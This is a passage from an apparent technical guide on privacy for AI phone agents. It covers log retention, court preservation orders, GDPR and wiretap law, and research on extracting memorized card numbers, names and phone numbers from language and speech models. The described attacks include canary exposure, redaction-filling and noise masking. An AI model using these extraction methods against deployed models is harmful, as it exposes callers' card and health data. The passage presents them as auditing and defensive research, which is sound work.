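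Some developers add random text, called a salt, before hashing. This stops attackers from using tables of hashes prepared in advance, but the log normally stores the salt next to the hash, so an attacker can still try all 100,000 candidates. Even with a deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second per attempt, the search takes less than three hours.

Birth dates are even easier to guess, and there are only 1,000 three-digit security codes.

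A keyed hash solves the problem as long as the key stays secret, because an attacker can't compute hashes of candidate values without it. The key must be stored where people who can read the log can't reach it. PCI DSS has required keyed hashes since 31 March 2025 when a company uses hashing to make stored card numbers unreadable. For most purposes, a random reference is simpler. The billing system assigns "card 70213" to the customer's saved card, and the log contains only that reference. Nobody can calculate the card number from it.

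### When a court stops the deletion

OpenAI's 30-day limit doesn't apply when the law requires the company to keep data longer. This exception became important in 2025, in the copyright case brought against OpenAI by The New York Times and other publishers. The publishers argued that users' conversations could show ChatGPT reproducing their articles, and that OpenAI was deleting this evidence.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered chats that users had deleted and data that OpenAI would have removed under its own policies or privacy laws. It affected most ChatGPT users and the companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. OpenAI objected that the order would force it to break its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected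 the objection in June.

The order didn't affect business customers with ZDR, since OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. It also didn't cover the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities.

In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement between the parties that, as of 26 September, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data. OpenAI went back to its normal deletion periods but had to keep the data it had already preserved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

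If an electricity supplier had used OpenAI without ZDR and told its callers that the model provider deletes everything within 30 days, it would have been wrong for more than four months, through no fault of its own. Its privacy notice should mention that legal orders can extend this period. Only data that nobody has stored is safe from such orders. The supplier could also receive one itself, in a dispute with a customer or a former employee, and would then have to suspend deletion for the calls concerned.

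### Auditing the agent with less text

The supplier also has good reasons to keep records. PCI SSC recommends that companies log enough, where possible, to audit the prompts an AI system received and the reasoning that led to its output. If companies also follow its advice to keep card numbers away from AI systems, the logged prompts won't contain them. Health data is harder to keep out of the logs because the agent sometimes needs it in its prompts.

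PCI DSS requires less logging than the advice recommends. Under Requirement 10, the audit log of a system in scope must record who did what, when, from where, whether it worked and which data or system it affected, but it doesn't have to include the text of a conversation. The company must keep the log for at least 12 months.

In the EU, the investment services law MiFID II requires firms to record phone calls about clients' orders and keep the recordings for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks. This duty gives firms a lawful basis under the GDPR for keeping those recordings, but not for keeping a developer's trace of the same call or a recording of a call about a forgotten password. An electricity supplier usually has no comparable duty, so it needs a different legal basis for keeping recordings.

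The supplier can meet most of these demands by storing events and text separately. It keeps a log of structured events for a year, with references to the text instead of the text, as the OpenTelemetry conventions allow. The text goes into a separate store with a much shorter retention limit, and employees need a specific reason to open it. The table shows this for the electricity call, with text kept for at most 30 days.

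| Step | Event log, kept for a year | Text store, kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Caller asks to pay the bill | Time, call number, request type | The caller's and the agent's words |
| Supplier takes the payment by keypad | Tool name, €120, "success", payment reference | Nothing from the capture |
| Caller asks for priority service | Tool name, "success", number of the register entry | The conversation, with the medical details redacted |
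| Developer opens the text | Developer's name, time and reason | Nothing new |

The event log still contains personal data, because the call number can be traced to the customer. But someone who steals the log learns that a customer paid €120 and nothing about dialysis. The separation fails if developers can write free text into the events, for example in an error message that quotes the caller. The supplier's software should accept only fixed fields.

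Deleting the record of what was said after 30 days makes errors harder to investigate. Suppose a customer complains after three months that the agent promised to waive a late fee. The supplier can tell from the event log that the agent never called the tool for waiving fees, but not whether it promised to waive one. The supplier may have to give the customer the benefit of the doubt. If it receives 100 such complaints a month and 85 arrive within the 30 days, it has to settle the other 15 without a record of the conversation.

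The supplier can reduce the number of unresolved complaints without keeping every call for longer. When a customer complains or an automatic check finds a mismatch, the software can exempt that call from deletion until the matter is closed. The supplier can also weigh the cost of unresolved complaints against the risk of keeping transcripts for another month or two, and extend the limit if the cost outweighs the risk.

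Separate access also slows routine debugging, since a developer who could once search all conversations for a strange reply now has to request them one at a time. Recording the version of the model and its instructions with each event partly makes up for this by letting developers recreate the situation with an invented caller. However, PCI SSC cautions that an AI system may respond differently to the same input.

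## What models memorize from text and speech

Deleting recordings and transcripts doesn't delete what a model has already learned from them. Developers want a model to learn general patterns, for example that callers read out sixteen digits when an agent asks for a card number. Memorization means the model also retains specific details from its training examples, such as one caller's card number or the fact that a household at a certain address depends on home dialysis.

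Suppose the electricity supplier fine-tunes a language model on a year of transcripts and uses it to answer the phone. A stranger's ability to extract another customer's details depends on what the model memorized and on the stranger's access to it. Someone with a copy of the model can see the probability of every possible next word, while a caller hears only the words the agent says.

### Three ways to test a model

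In an extraction test, the tester gives the model the words that preceded a secret in the training data, such as "my card number is", and checks whether it continues with the right digits. If it does, and nobody could have guessed them, that is strong evidence that the model memorized the secret. A failed test is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a different prompt might have worked. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that word-for-word memorization doesn't necessarily predict what someone can extract with ordinary questions, so the supplier should also ask the model questions such as "Who on Harbour Street is on dialysis?"

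Testers can also plant canaries, which are invented strings that they add to the data before training, so they know exactly what the secret is and how often it occurs. The test card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 would make a bad canary because it appears on many public web pages, and the model may have already learned it from them.

A membership inference test estimates whether a particular record was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model performs better on it than on similar records. The test doesn't reveal the record's contents, but membership alone can be sensitive. If the supplier trains a model only on calls from households with priority service, anyone who can show that a neighbor's call was in the training data learns that the neighbor's household is probably vulnerable.

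### The exposure of a card number and a security code

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced a measure called exposure for canaries. After training, the tester calculates how probable the model considers the canary and every other string of the same format. Sorting them from most to least probable gives the canary's rank, and then:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

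Each additional bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In one experiment, the researchers added "The random number is 281265017" to a set of financial news articles. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and the trained model ranked this one first, so its exposure was log₂(1,000,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. The runner-up differed from it by one digit. A canary that has no effect on the model has a typical exposure of 1 bit, because it has a 50% chance of ranking in the top half.

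If an attacker knows the first six digits of a 16-digit card number, nine digits remain unknown, because the last is the Luhn check digit and can be calculated from the others. That again leaves a billion candidates. A three-digit security code has only a thousand.

| | Card number with known first six digits | Three-digit security code |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Highest possible exposure | 29.9 bits | 9.97 bits |
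| Rank at an exposure of 9.97 bits | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Chance of ranking first without memorization | One in a billion | One in a thousand |

An exposure of about 10 bits therefore means that an attacker would guess the security code on the first try but would need around a million tries to guess the card number. Ranking first is also much weaker evidence of memorization for a code than for a card number. If the supplier checked 5,000 real codes, about five would rank first by luck. To test whether the model memorizes codes, the supplier would have to plant many of them and count how many rank first. If it planted 1,000, one ranking first would not be evidence of memorization, but 50 would be clear evidence.

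Calculating a billion probabilities takes a long time, so testers usually compare the canary with a random sample of candidates. If the model rates the canary as more probable than all of a million random candidates, its exposure is probably around 20 bits or more. Carlini and colleagues also fitted a curve to the probabilities to estimate higher values, which is why some of their published exposures exceed the theoretical maximum.

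### Early results from email

The researchers also looked for real secrets in models trained on the Enron corpus, a set of several hundred thousand emails from the bankrupt energy company, released by a US regulator. They trained a separate small model for each of several employees, using that employee's messages. The emails contained ten card and social security numbers, and the researchers extracted three of them, including two card numbers, within a few hours.

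The two extracted card numbers had exposures of 48 and 52 bits, close to the maximum of about 53 for sixteen unknown digits. The search did not find another card number, which had an exposure of 36 bits. But an exposure of 36 bits reduces ten quadrillion possible numbers to about 150,000, so failing to extract a number doesn't mean that the model retained nothing about it.

The results were very different for Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. Carlini and colleagues planted random phrases in its training data between one and 10,000 times. The rarest showed no sign of memorization, and even those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits, far too little for extraction. Each Enron model, by contrast, made many passes over a few megabytes of text.

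Later studies found that training data is easier to extract when the model is larger, the data is repeated more often in the training set, or the prompt is longer, according to the overview in Wang and Asokan (2026), *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*.

### How much of the leakage is guesswork

A model that produces the right email address may have guessed it from the person's name rather than memorized it. Given the name Anna Berg, many people would also try anna.berg@gmail.com. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that such guesses account for most of the leakage that earlier studies reported.

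The researchers tested three models with up to 13 billion parameters (weights) in 32 languages. All three were trained on a public collection of web pages, so the researchers could look up what was in the training data. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The largest model correctly completed 1.08 percent of the email addresses and 0.23 percent of the phone numbers.

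The researchers then measured how much of each item already appeared in the prompt. For phone numbers that the largest model got right, the overlap averaged 85 percent, compared with 18 percent for those it got wrong. The prompt often contained a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. When the researchers excluded prompts with a large overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero. Eight membership tests did little better than chance.

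Call transcripts contain the same kind of hint. If the agent mishears a card number and the caller repeats it, the model can copy the second version from the first without having memorized anything. A fair test for memorization has to exclude the earlier mention from the prompt.

The study is good evidence that strangers' phone numbers are hard to extract from models trained on the open web. It doesn't cover fine-tuning, which is how the supplier would use its calls. Fine-tuning makes several passes over a much smaller set of documents.

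### Filling the gaps in redacted emails

Wang and Asokan studied fine-tuning with a control for lucky guesses. They fine-tuned two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron emails, going over the emails five times. Unlike ordinary language models, which write from left to right, diffusion models start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides.

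They then took 100-token passages, showed the model half of each and had it fill in the rest. The table shows the share of email addresses and phone numbers that LLaDA recovered from emails in its training data and from other Enron emails.

| Visible half of the passage | Email addresses, training data | Email addresses, other emails | Phone numbers, training data | Phone numbers, other emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
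| Beginning | 1.95% | 0.12% | 1.75% | 0.05% |
| End | 2.20% | 0.00% | 1.43% | 0.09% |
| Both ends | 6.33% | 0.11% | 4.56% | 0.05% |
| Middle | 2.71% | 0.05% | 4.56% | 0.16% |

The other emails gave the model similar hints, so guessing can't explain a difference this large. The phone number results are less precise, since they come from only 450 passages per row and varied considerably between training runs.

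The researchers also simulated an attacker who has a redacted copy of the training data and uses the model to fill in each missing item from the surrounding text. After fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered 40.5 percent of the email addresses and 28.9 percent of the phone numbers, up from 1.4 and 0.3 percent before. Part of the increase for email addresses may come from learning how Enron formed its addresses, but a learned pattern is less likely to explain the increase for complete phone numbers.

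This attack matters for a supplier that redacts its archive but trains on the original transcripts. Someone who stole the redacted archive could use the model to fill in the redacted details.

The risk extends beyond diffusion models to ordinary language models. LLaMA-2-7B, fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9 percent of the email addresses when given the text before them. The figure rose to 49.9 percent when the researchers generated 16 candidates for each address and picked the one that best fitted the text after it.

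Further training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorized. Wang and Asokan trained the fine-tuned LLaDA again on general questions and answers. It then recovered fewer email addresses, but in three of the four arrangements it recovered about as many phone numbers as before, or slightly more. They suggest that ordinary text overwrites email addresses more easily than it overwrites arbitrary digits.

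### Names that appear only in the input

The supplier might train a model to write call summaries without names, but the transcripts it learns from would still contain them. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) examined a similar case in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They trained models to write a follow-up plan from the rest of each summary, then tried to extract the names of patients and other people.

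Given the 50 tokens before a name, Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name only once before fine-tuning and once after. When the name's first letter was added as a hint, its correct answers rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, although these included only 15 different names. With the same hint, the larger Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers fell from 83 to 48 after fine-tuning.

The researchers also counted every answer that matched any name in the data. The small model produced 11,754 matches after fine-tuning with the first-letter hint, but it had already produced 9,638 before training on any hospital records, so most of the matches are probably common names. The study shows that models can memorize names they never have to write, but the increase was small and inconsistent.

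It also complicates the rule that repetition makes extraction easier. How often a name occurred explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often the small model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (which sets the size of each training adjustment) about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and its usefulness for the task matter more. A caller's name in a standard greeting may therefore be safer than one in the middle of a complaint, even if it occurs more often.

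### Why rare numbers are hard to protect

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied which training choices increase memorization. They split each data set in half and trained one model on each half. Both models can learn patterns the halves share, so if one model assigns a much higher probability to a phone number than the other does, it has probably memorized that number from its own half.

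The data sets were student essays with real personal details, invented job applications, and medical case reports with invented patient numbers added. Models memorized more from small data sets and at high learning rates. They also memorized more when training continued after performance on new examples had stopped improving. Larger models didn't consistently memorize more if training stopped at that point.

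Stopping training when overall performance stops improving is standard practice, but it protects rare secrets least. In one experiment, 20 of the 2,000 training examples asked for an applicant's favorite number, each with a random four-digit answer that appeared nowhere else. The model memorized these numbers far more strongly than when it trained on the same 20 examples alone. Training on those 20 stopped after one pass because they offered nothing to generalize from. In the larger set, the other 1,980 examples kept improving the model's overall performance for several more passes, and each pass gave it another chance to memorize the numbers.

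A model can likewise memorize a card number from a customer call while it is still getting better at handling greetings, bills and tariffs, and the supplier's usual performance measures won't reveal this.

The medical test is the closest match to the dialysis example. During training, the model learned to give the diagnosis from a case report that included a patient number. The researchers then gave it only the patient number and asked for the diagnosis. A model could similarly link a customer's address to dialysis, even if it never repeats a sentence from the call. But an attacker would find it hard to tell such a memory from a guess. If callers usually give one of 20 medical reasons, exposure is at most 4.3 bits, and one guess in 20 is right by luck.

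### Speech recognition models that fill in silence

Speech recognition models can memorize training data too. *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack called noise masking. The attacker replaces a word in a recording with noise or silence and checks what the model outputs in its place.

Researchers trained a model on about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks and then masked the names that followed "mister". For example, the model transcribed "mister [noise] was somehow" as "mister havisham was somehow". The correct name was Soames, but Havisham also appeared in the training data. The table shows the results when the names were masked with silence.

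| Recording | Correct name | Any name from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings | 11.8% | 55.2% |
| Synthetic voices reading the training sentences | 1.6% | 32.0% |
| New recordings of other sentences | 0.9% | 49.1% |
| Synthetic voices reading other sentences | 1.9% | 35.8% |

The model can't have memorized the correct name from a sentence it was never trained on, so the 0.9 and 1.9 percent are lucky guesses. The model did no better when synthetic voices read the training sentences. Only the original recordings produced the 11.8 percent, which is the evidence for memorization.

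Redacted call recordings contain all this attack needs, because they keep the caller's own voice and put silence in place of the sensitive words. If the supplier trained a speech recognition model on the original recordings and someone stole the redacted ones, the thief could play them to the model. The length of the gap also helps the attacker. With a fixed length of silence, the share of correct names fell to about 6 percent, so a redaction tool that always inserts the same length of silence would reveal less. A card number is much harder to recover than a name, because all sixteen digits have to be right and the model can't use a list of familiar names.

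Training only on audio, without transcripts, doesn't remove the risk. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, attacked a model first trained this way. They then taught it to transcribe using other recordings, from which they had removed names that followed a title. Noise masking still recovered the correct name from about 1.5 percent of the tested recordings, and never from recordings outside the training data. When the attackers discarded doubtful answers, up to 8.5 percent of the rest were correct.

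Training text can also leak through a speech recognition model. Many of these models work with a language model that helps choose between similar-sounding words. In *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022) planted random strings in the language model's training text and designed a test for whether they were memorized, which only requires sending audio to the combined system. A supplier that uses old transcripts to improve its speech recognition should therefore test the combined system.

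### The test with sped-up speech

A speech recognition model can transcribe a training recording correctly without having memorized it. To test for memorization, Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, had synthetic voices read seven random words at four times the normal speed. Models that hadn't been trained on these recordings got almost every character wrong, so a correct transcript was a clear sign of memorization.

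The researchers planted the recordings between one and 16 times in the training data of two models, with 300 million and 600 million parameters. They compared each canary's error rate with those of 20,000 similar recordings that the models hadn't trained on, which limits exposure to 14.3 bits. Canaries that occurred 16 times almost always reached this limit in the larger model. At normal speed, the same test had shown little memorization, because the models transcribed new recordings almost as well as the planted ones.

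A model can also show signs of memorizing something that occurred only once in its training data. In *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (Wang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study with the larger model, canaries that occurred once had an average exposure of 4.8 bits, which corresponds to a rank of about 700 out of 20,000.

The audits show that large speech recognition models can memorize individual recordings, but not that an attacker could extract the words. The testers played the planted recording to the model, and an attacker who had a recording of a caller's card number would already have the number. Noise masking shows how an attacker could extract some of the memorized information without the recording.

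The 2023 study also tested gradient clipping, a countermeasure that limits how much training examples can change the model's weights. When each example was limited separately, exposure fell to about 1 bit, the level expected by chance, even for canaries that occurred 16 times. But this made training much slower, so the researchers also tried limiting the average change from the four examples that each processor handles at once.

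| Training method | Word errors, smaller model | Word errors, larger model | Training steps per second, smaller model | Training steps per second, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 4.44% | 4.00% | 2.50 | 2.03 |
| Clipping each example | 4.95% | 4.09% | 1.74 | 0.95 |
| Clipping the average of four | 4.57% | 3.87% | 2.55 | 1.96 |

Clipping the average gradient barely slowed training and made the larger model slightly more accurate. It protected frequently repeated canaries less well than clipping each example's gradient did. In the 2024 study, it left no detectable memorization of canaries that occurred up to four times, and an average exposure of 2.1 bits for those that occurred 16 times. Clipping alone gives no mathematical guarantee, unlike differential privacy, which also adds random noise.

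### Recognizing a caller in the training data

Average results from membership tests on speech models can hide large differences between speakers. In *Evaluating the Vulnerability of End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, Shah, Szurley and colleagues (2021) could tell whether a recording had been in the training data with precision and recall above 60 percent. Against a model trained with strong measures to prevent overfitting, their accuracy fell to 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Yet for 25.3 percent of the speakers, more than three quarters of the recordings that the test attributed to the training data did come from it.

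An attacker may not need a recording from the training data. *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features* (2024) also tests whether any of a person's speech was in the training data when the tester doesn't know which recordings were used. Someone with a voice message from a customer could try this on the supplier's model. Callers could also use it to check whether a company had trained on their voice without permission.

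### What this means for customer calls

None of these studies reports extracting a card number from a model trained on calls, but this is only weak reassurance because none of them trained a model on real customer calls. The closest result is the two card numbers from the Enron emails.

A card number that a caller says once, in one of a million calls, is the hardest for an attacker to extract. The model has few chances to memorize it, and the transcript may break it into pieces or contain a wrong digit. Smart Compose showed no sign of memorizing phrases this rare. A caller attacking the agent by phone would also lack access to the model's probabilities, which Carlini and colleagues used to find the Enron card numbers.

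But a number the caller says once may appear many times in the training data. In a cascade, a card number given in the fourth of ten turns appears in seven requests to the model, because each request repeats the earlier turns. If the supplier trains on its logged requests rather than one transcript per call, it trains on seven copies, or 21 over three passes through the data. The number may also appear in a tool call and in the agent's confirmation. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, a small translation model fully memorized a number that occurred four times among 100,000 sentence pairs.

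Fine-tuning on a small set of calls is riskier than training on all of them. If callers read out their card number in 5 percent of payment calls and redaction misses 2 percent of those numbers, a set of 2,000 payment calls still contains about two card numbers. That is fewer than the 20 secrets in the experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, but the situation is otherwise similar: a few random numbers in a small set of calls that are easy to learn from.

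Frequent callers face a higher risk. A customer who reads out the same card number every month for a year gives the redaction software twelve chances to miss it. If the software misses 2 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one copy gets through is about 22 percent. The errors may not be independent, though. The software may work poorly on a customer's accent and miss the number repeatedly, which puts several copies in the training data.

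Fixed scripts help attackers in a different way. If the agent always says "Please read me the long number on the front of your card", anyone who has called the supplier knows which words came before the card numbers in the training data and can use them as a prompt. The attacker doesn't have to target a particular customer, since any working card number will do. The prompt doesn't determine whose number the model might produce, so it is less useful for finding out about one person's dialysis.

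Speech-to-speech models are harder to judge because the speech experiments all used speech recognition models, which mostly transcribe audio. A speech-to-speech model also generates replies, so an attacker could try both text prompts and recordings with gaps. The success rates for audiobooks don't show how well either attack would work on phone calls.

The supplier can measure the risk for its own model before putting it on the phone line. It could add invented card numbers to copies of real calls, with 20 numbers that occur once, 20 that occur four times and 20 that occur 16 times, then train a test model on these calls exactly as it plans to train the final one. If the numbers that occur once have exposures around 1 bit, the supplier has found no memorization of single mentions. If they reach 20 bits, about a thousand candidates remain out of a billion, and the supplier shouldn't use the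 model. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the data, the model or the number of passes, because each can change how much the model memorizes.

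## Using calls for training: permission, filtering and privacy-preserving methods

The best time to prevent memorization is before training, when the electricity supplier can still choose which calls to train a model on. By then, the supplier also has to know whether it is allowed to use them.

### From the archive to the training set

Developers usually start by selecting calls from the archive. They learn most from calls that went wrong, so they often pick those in which the agent misunderstood the caller or had to transfer the call. This can increase the share of sensitive material because, for example, a caller who struggles with the keypad is more likely both to read out a card number and to have the call selected.

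The calls then need labels, which are the answers the model should learn to give. For speech recognition, the label is a correct transcript. Human labelers hear any sensitive data that redaction missed. Wang and colleagues report that another model transcribed most of the recordings in Google's voice search data, while people transcribed a small, anonymized portion.

When the supplier fine-tunes a language model, each training example contains a conversation up to some point and the reply the agent should have given. Training adjusts the weights to make that reply more probable. A speech recognition model learns from recordings paired with their transcripts.

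Developers set some calls aside as a test set and may keep them for years, so that they can compare versions of a model on the same calls. They may also send them to several speech recognition companies to find out which is most accurate. A call that the supplier deletes from its archive after 30 days can therefore remain in a folder that nobody lists as customer data. If every copy carries the original call's ID and an expiry date, the supplier can find it when the caller asks for erasure.

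### Providers' terms for training

The supplier's providers may also want to train on the calls. Their default policies on this differ, even between services from the same company. The table shows OpenAI's current policy and three other companies' terms as of 2025.

| Provider | Default | Exceptions and choices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, developer services | No training on customers' data | Customers can opt in |
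| Anthropic, commercial services | No training on customers' data | Customers can opt in; Anthropic may also use material they send as feedback |
| Google, Gemini developer service | Google may use data from unpaid use to improve its products, but not data from paid use | In Europe, the paid terms also cover unpaid use |
| Deepgram, speech recognition | Audio may go into a program for improving its models | Developers can opt out with a setting in each request |

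These terms change, so the supplier should have the ones it relies on written into its contract. An opt-out that must be set in each request is also easy to forget. If developers add a second program to transcribe voicemail and leave out the setting, that audio can be used for training even though calls on the main phone line are still excluded.

Calls submitted as feedback can also still be used for training when the provider's default is not to train on calls. A developer who reports a bad answer may attach the whole conversation, including the caller's remark about dialysis. The supplier should require developers to use only invented calls when reporting problems. It should also ask whether the provider's no-training promise covers the classifiers that detect misuse, because a provider may treat safety review separately from training its main models.

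Companies that sell finished voice agents can have broader terms. ConverseNow makes an agent that takes phone orders for restaurants. Under its privacy policy, quoted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the company uses information to improve its "ordering platform, advertisements, products, and services". The order also quotes Amazon Connect terms from an earlier lawsuit, which let Amazon use call content to develop its own and its affiliates' AI.

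### When training is lawful and a model is anonymous

Under the GDPR, training is a different purpose from answering the call and needs its own legal basis. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that developing a conversational agent to assist users can be a legitimate interest, but the training must be necessary for that interest. Using real calls isn't necessary if a model that involves no personal data would serve the purpose. The supplier should therefore try invented calls first and record how much worse the resulting agent is.

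The supplier then has to weigh its interest against those of its callers, who may not expect a call about a bill to be used to train a model. The EDPB lists measures that can help, such as letting people opt out without giving a reason and waiting after collecting the data before using it, so that they have time to opt out. Legitimate interests don't lift the ban on processing health data, so the supplier would still need an exemption to train on the remark about dialysis.

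Whether the GDPR applies to the finished model depends on whether the model is anonymous. For the EDPB to consider it anonymous, the likelihood of someone extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through queries even by accident, must be insignificant for every person in the training data. It isn't enough that the model consists of numbers. The assessment has to cover all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

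This test is hard for a model trained on calls to pass, because one extractable card number among a million calls is enough to fail it. The supplier also can't assume that attackers will only talk to the agent by phone, because the EDPB wants the assessment to cover direct access to the model, including unauthorised access. Authorities may still expect less testing of an internal model than of one that anyone can download.

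Passing a test shows only that a model resists the attacks in that test. The supplier also needs records of how it chose and filtered the data and who tested the model. If an authority can't confirm from these records that the measures worked, it may conclude that the supplier has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Some models, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous whatever the records contain.

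If a company trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend on who uses it and whether it still contains personal data.

| Situation | Consequence for using the model |
|---|---|
| The supplier trained it, and it retains personal data | The authority decides case by case, and the original breach weakens a claim of legitimate interests |
| A provider trained it, and the supplier uses it while it retains personal data | The supplier must show that it checked the model's origin, including any findings by authorities or courts |
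| Whoever trained it has since made it anonymous | The GDPR doesn't cover the model's operation if this involves no personal data, but it does cover new callers' data |

An authority can fine the company, restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawful part of the data. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole data set or the model, provided this is proportionate. It may take into account that the company can retrain the model. A supplier that knows which calls went into which model is therefore better able to keep its agent running.

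### The Alexa recordings

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty to settle a complaint from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Justice Department that it had kept voice recordings from its assistant, Alexa, for too long. Amazon also used the recordings to improve its software. The case rested partly on COPPA, a US law that lets companies keep data from children under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose of collecting it.

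According to the complaint, Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for deletion, and sometimes kept the transcripts even then. Amazon had said it stored them partly to improve its speech recognition. Children speak differently from adults, which makes their recordings useful for training, but the FTC didn't accept this as a reason to keep them forever. Amazon disputed the allegations.

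The settlement barred Amazon from using recordings covered by deletion requests to create or improve its models. Deleting the original data doesn't always satisfy US regulators. On the same day as the Amazon settlement, the FTC announced another requiring Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

### Whether a vendor that could train on calls is an eavesdropper

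California's 1967 wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), prohibits outsiders from secretly listening to calls without the consent of everyone on the line. People can claim $5,000 per violation, so a class action by 10,000 callers could cost $50 million. The law doesn't treat a party to a call as an eavesdropper, so lawsuits against AI vendors depend on whether the vendor counts as part of the company being called or as a separate listener.

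Courts disagree on when a vendor counts as an outsider to a call. Some treat it as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, if it uses the calls only on the customer's behalf. Others treat it as an outsider if it is capable of using them for its own purposes, even if it doesn't.

In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies sued over Google's call center AI, which can talk to callers and assist employees. CIPA exempts phone companies and their agents, and the court dismissed the case in June 2024 because it considered Google an agent of Verizon, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Dismisses Complaint Accusing Google of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2024). The callers amended their complaint, and in February 2025 the court let the case proceed.

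Google argued that it didn't train on the calls without its business customers' consent. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that the court found Google's alleged ability to train on them sufficient at this stage. The judge reasoned that Google wouldn't have reserved a conditional right to do something it couldn't do, Top Class Actions (2025) reported. A promise not to train may therefore be a weak defense if the same contract allows training under certain conditions.

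The ConverseNow case is closer to the electricity call. Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's restaurant and gave her name, address and credit card details to ConverseNow's agent, believing that only Domino's was on the line. ConverseNow argued that it was merely Domino's tool. In August 2025, the court adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. Under its reading, a vendor that is able to use a call for another purpose may be liable for intercepting it, but a separate clause of the law applies only if the vendor actually uses what it learned.

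In both cases, the court had to assume that the callers' allegations were true, so neither ruling establishes that the vendor broke the law. In *Ambriz*, Google has again asked the court to dismiss the case, this time in response to a third amended complaint. It argues that its customers had told callers about outside service providers, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). Google filed its last written reply in September 2026.

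Later rulings have differed. In November 2025, another California court applied the capability test to the call-analysis company Invoca and let the case against it continue. In January 2026, an Illinois court dismissed a claim against RingCentral, which transcribes and analyzes calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, attribute the difference partly to the law involved. The Illinois case relied only on the federal Wiretap Act, which exempts what communication providers do in the ordinary course of business, and the court considered AI analysis part of RingCentral's core service.

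Another defense concerns the phone equipment. In June 2026, a court ruled in *Guerra v. Papa John's* that computers making internet calls aren't "landline" phones under section 632.7 of CIPA. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for companies facing such suits, calls this a powerful shield. But Taylor sued under sections 631 and 632, so the ruling wouldn't have ended that case. The firm still recommends a clear announcement before any employee or vendor joins the call.

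*The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that the capability test may not survive *Popa*. Under that ruling, routine website tracking doesn't cause enough harm for a federal lawsuit unless it collects private or embarrassing information. The paper's argument seems weaker for phone calls, where people may mention card numbers and illnesses. The Illinois court found that secret listening was a sufficient injury, though it dismissed the claim on other grounds.

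*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that callers are still filing suits over voice agents. A company with callers in California should choose a vendor whose contract gives the vendor no right to use calls for its own purposes, and the company's announcement should tell callers what the vendor does.

### Real card numbers in test environments

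PCI DSS requirement 6.5.5 prohibits live card numbers in pre-production environments, where developers build and test software, unless the company protects those environments as strictly as its systems for handling card data. A test set of 500 real payment calls could therefore bring the developers' machines and the labeling software under PCI DSS. The exception doesn't apply to security codes, which a merchant can't store after authorization in any environment.

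Invented card numbers avoid the problem, but the supplier has to choose them carefully. A random number that passes the Luhn checksum may belong to someone. One that fails can't be a valid card number, but a detector that relies on the checksum will ignore it. The supplier can combine published test numbers with invented ones that fail. Under requirement 6.5.6, it also has to remove test data before a system goes live.

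PCI DSS doesn't address whether a model that has memorized a card number is storing it. If a tester can extract the number, the supplier would struggle to argue that the model isn't storing it. Encrypting the model wouldn't make the number unreadable, because the model has to be decrypted to run. Suppliers can avoid the question by following PCI SSC's advice to keep card data out of training sets.

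### Choosing and changing the calls

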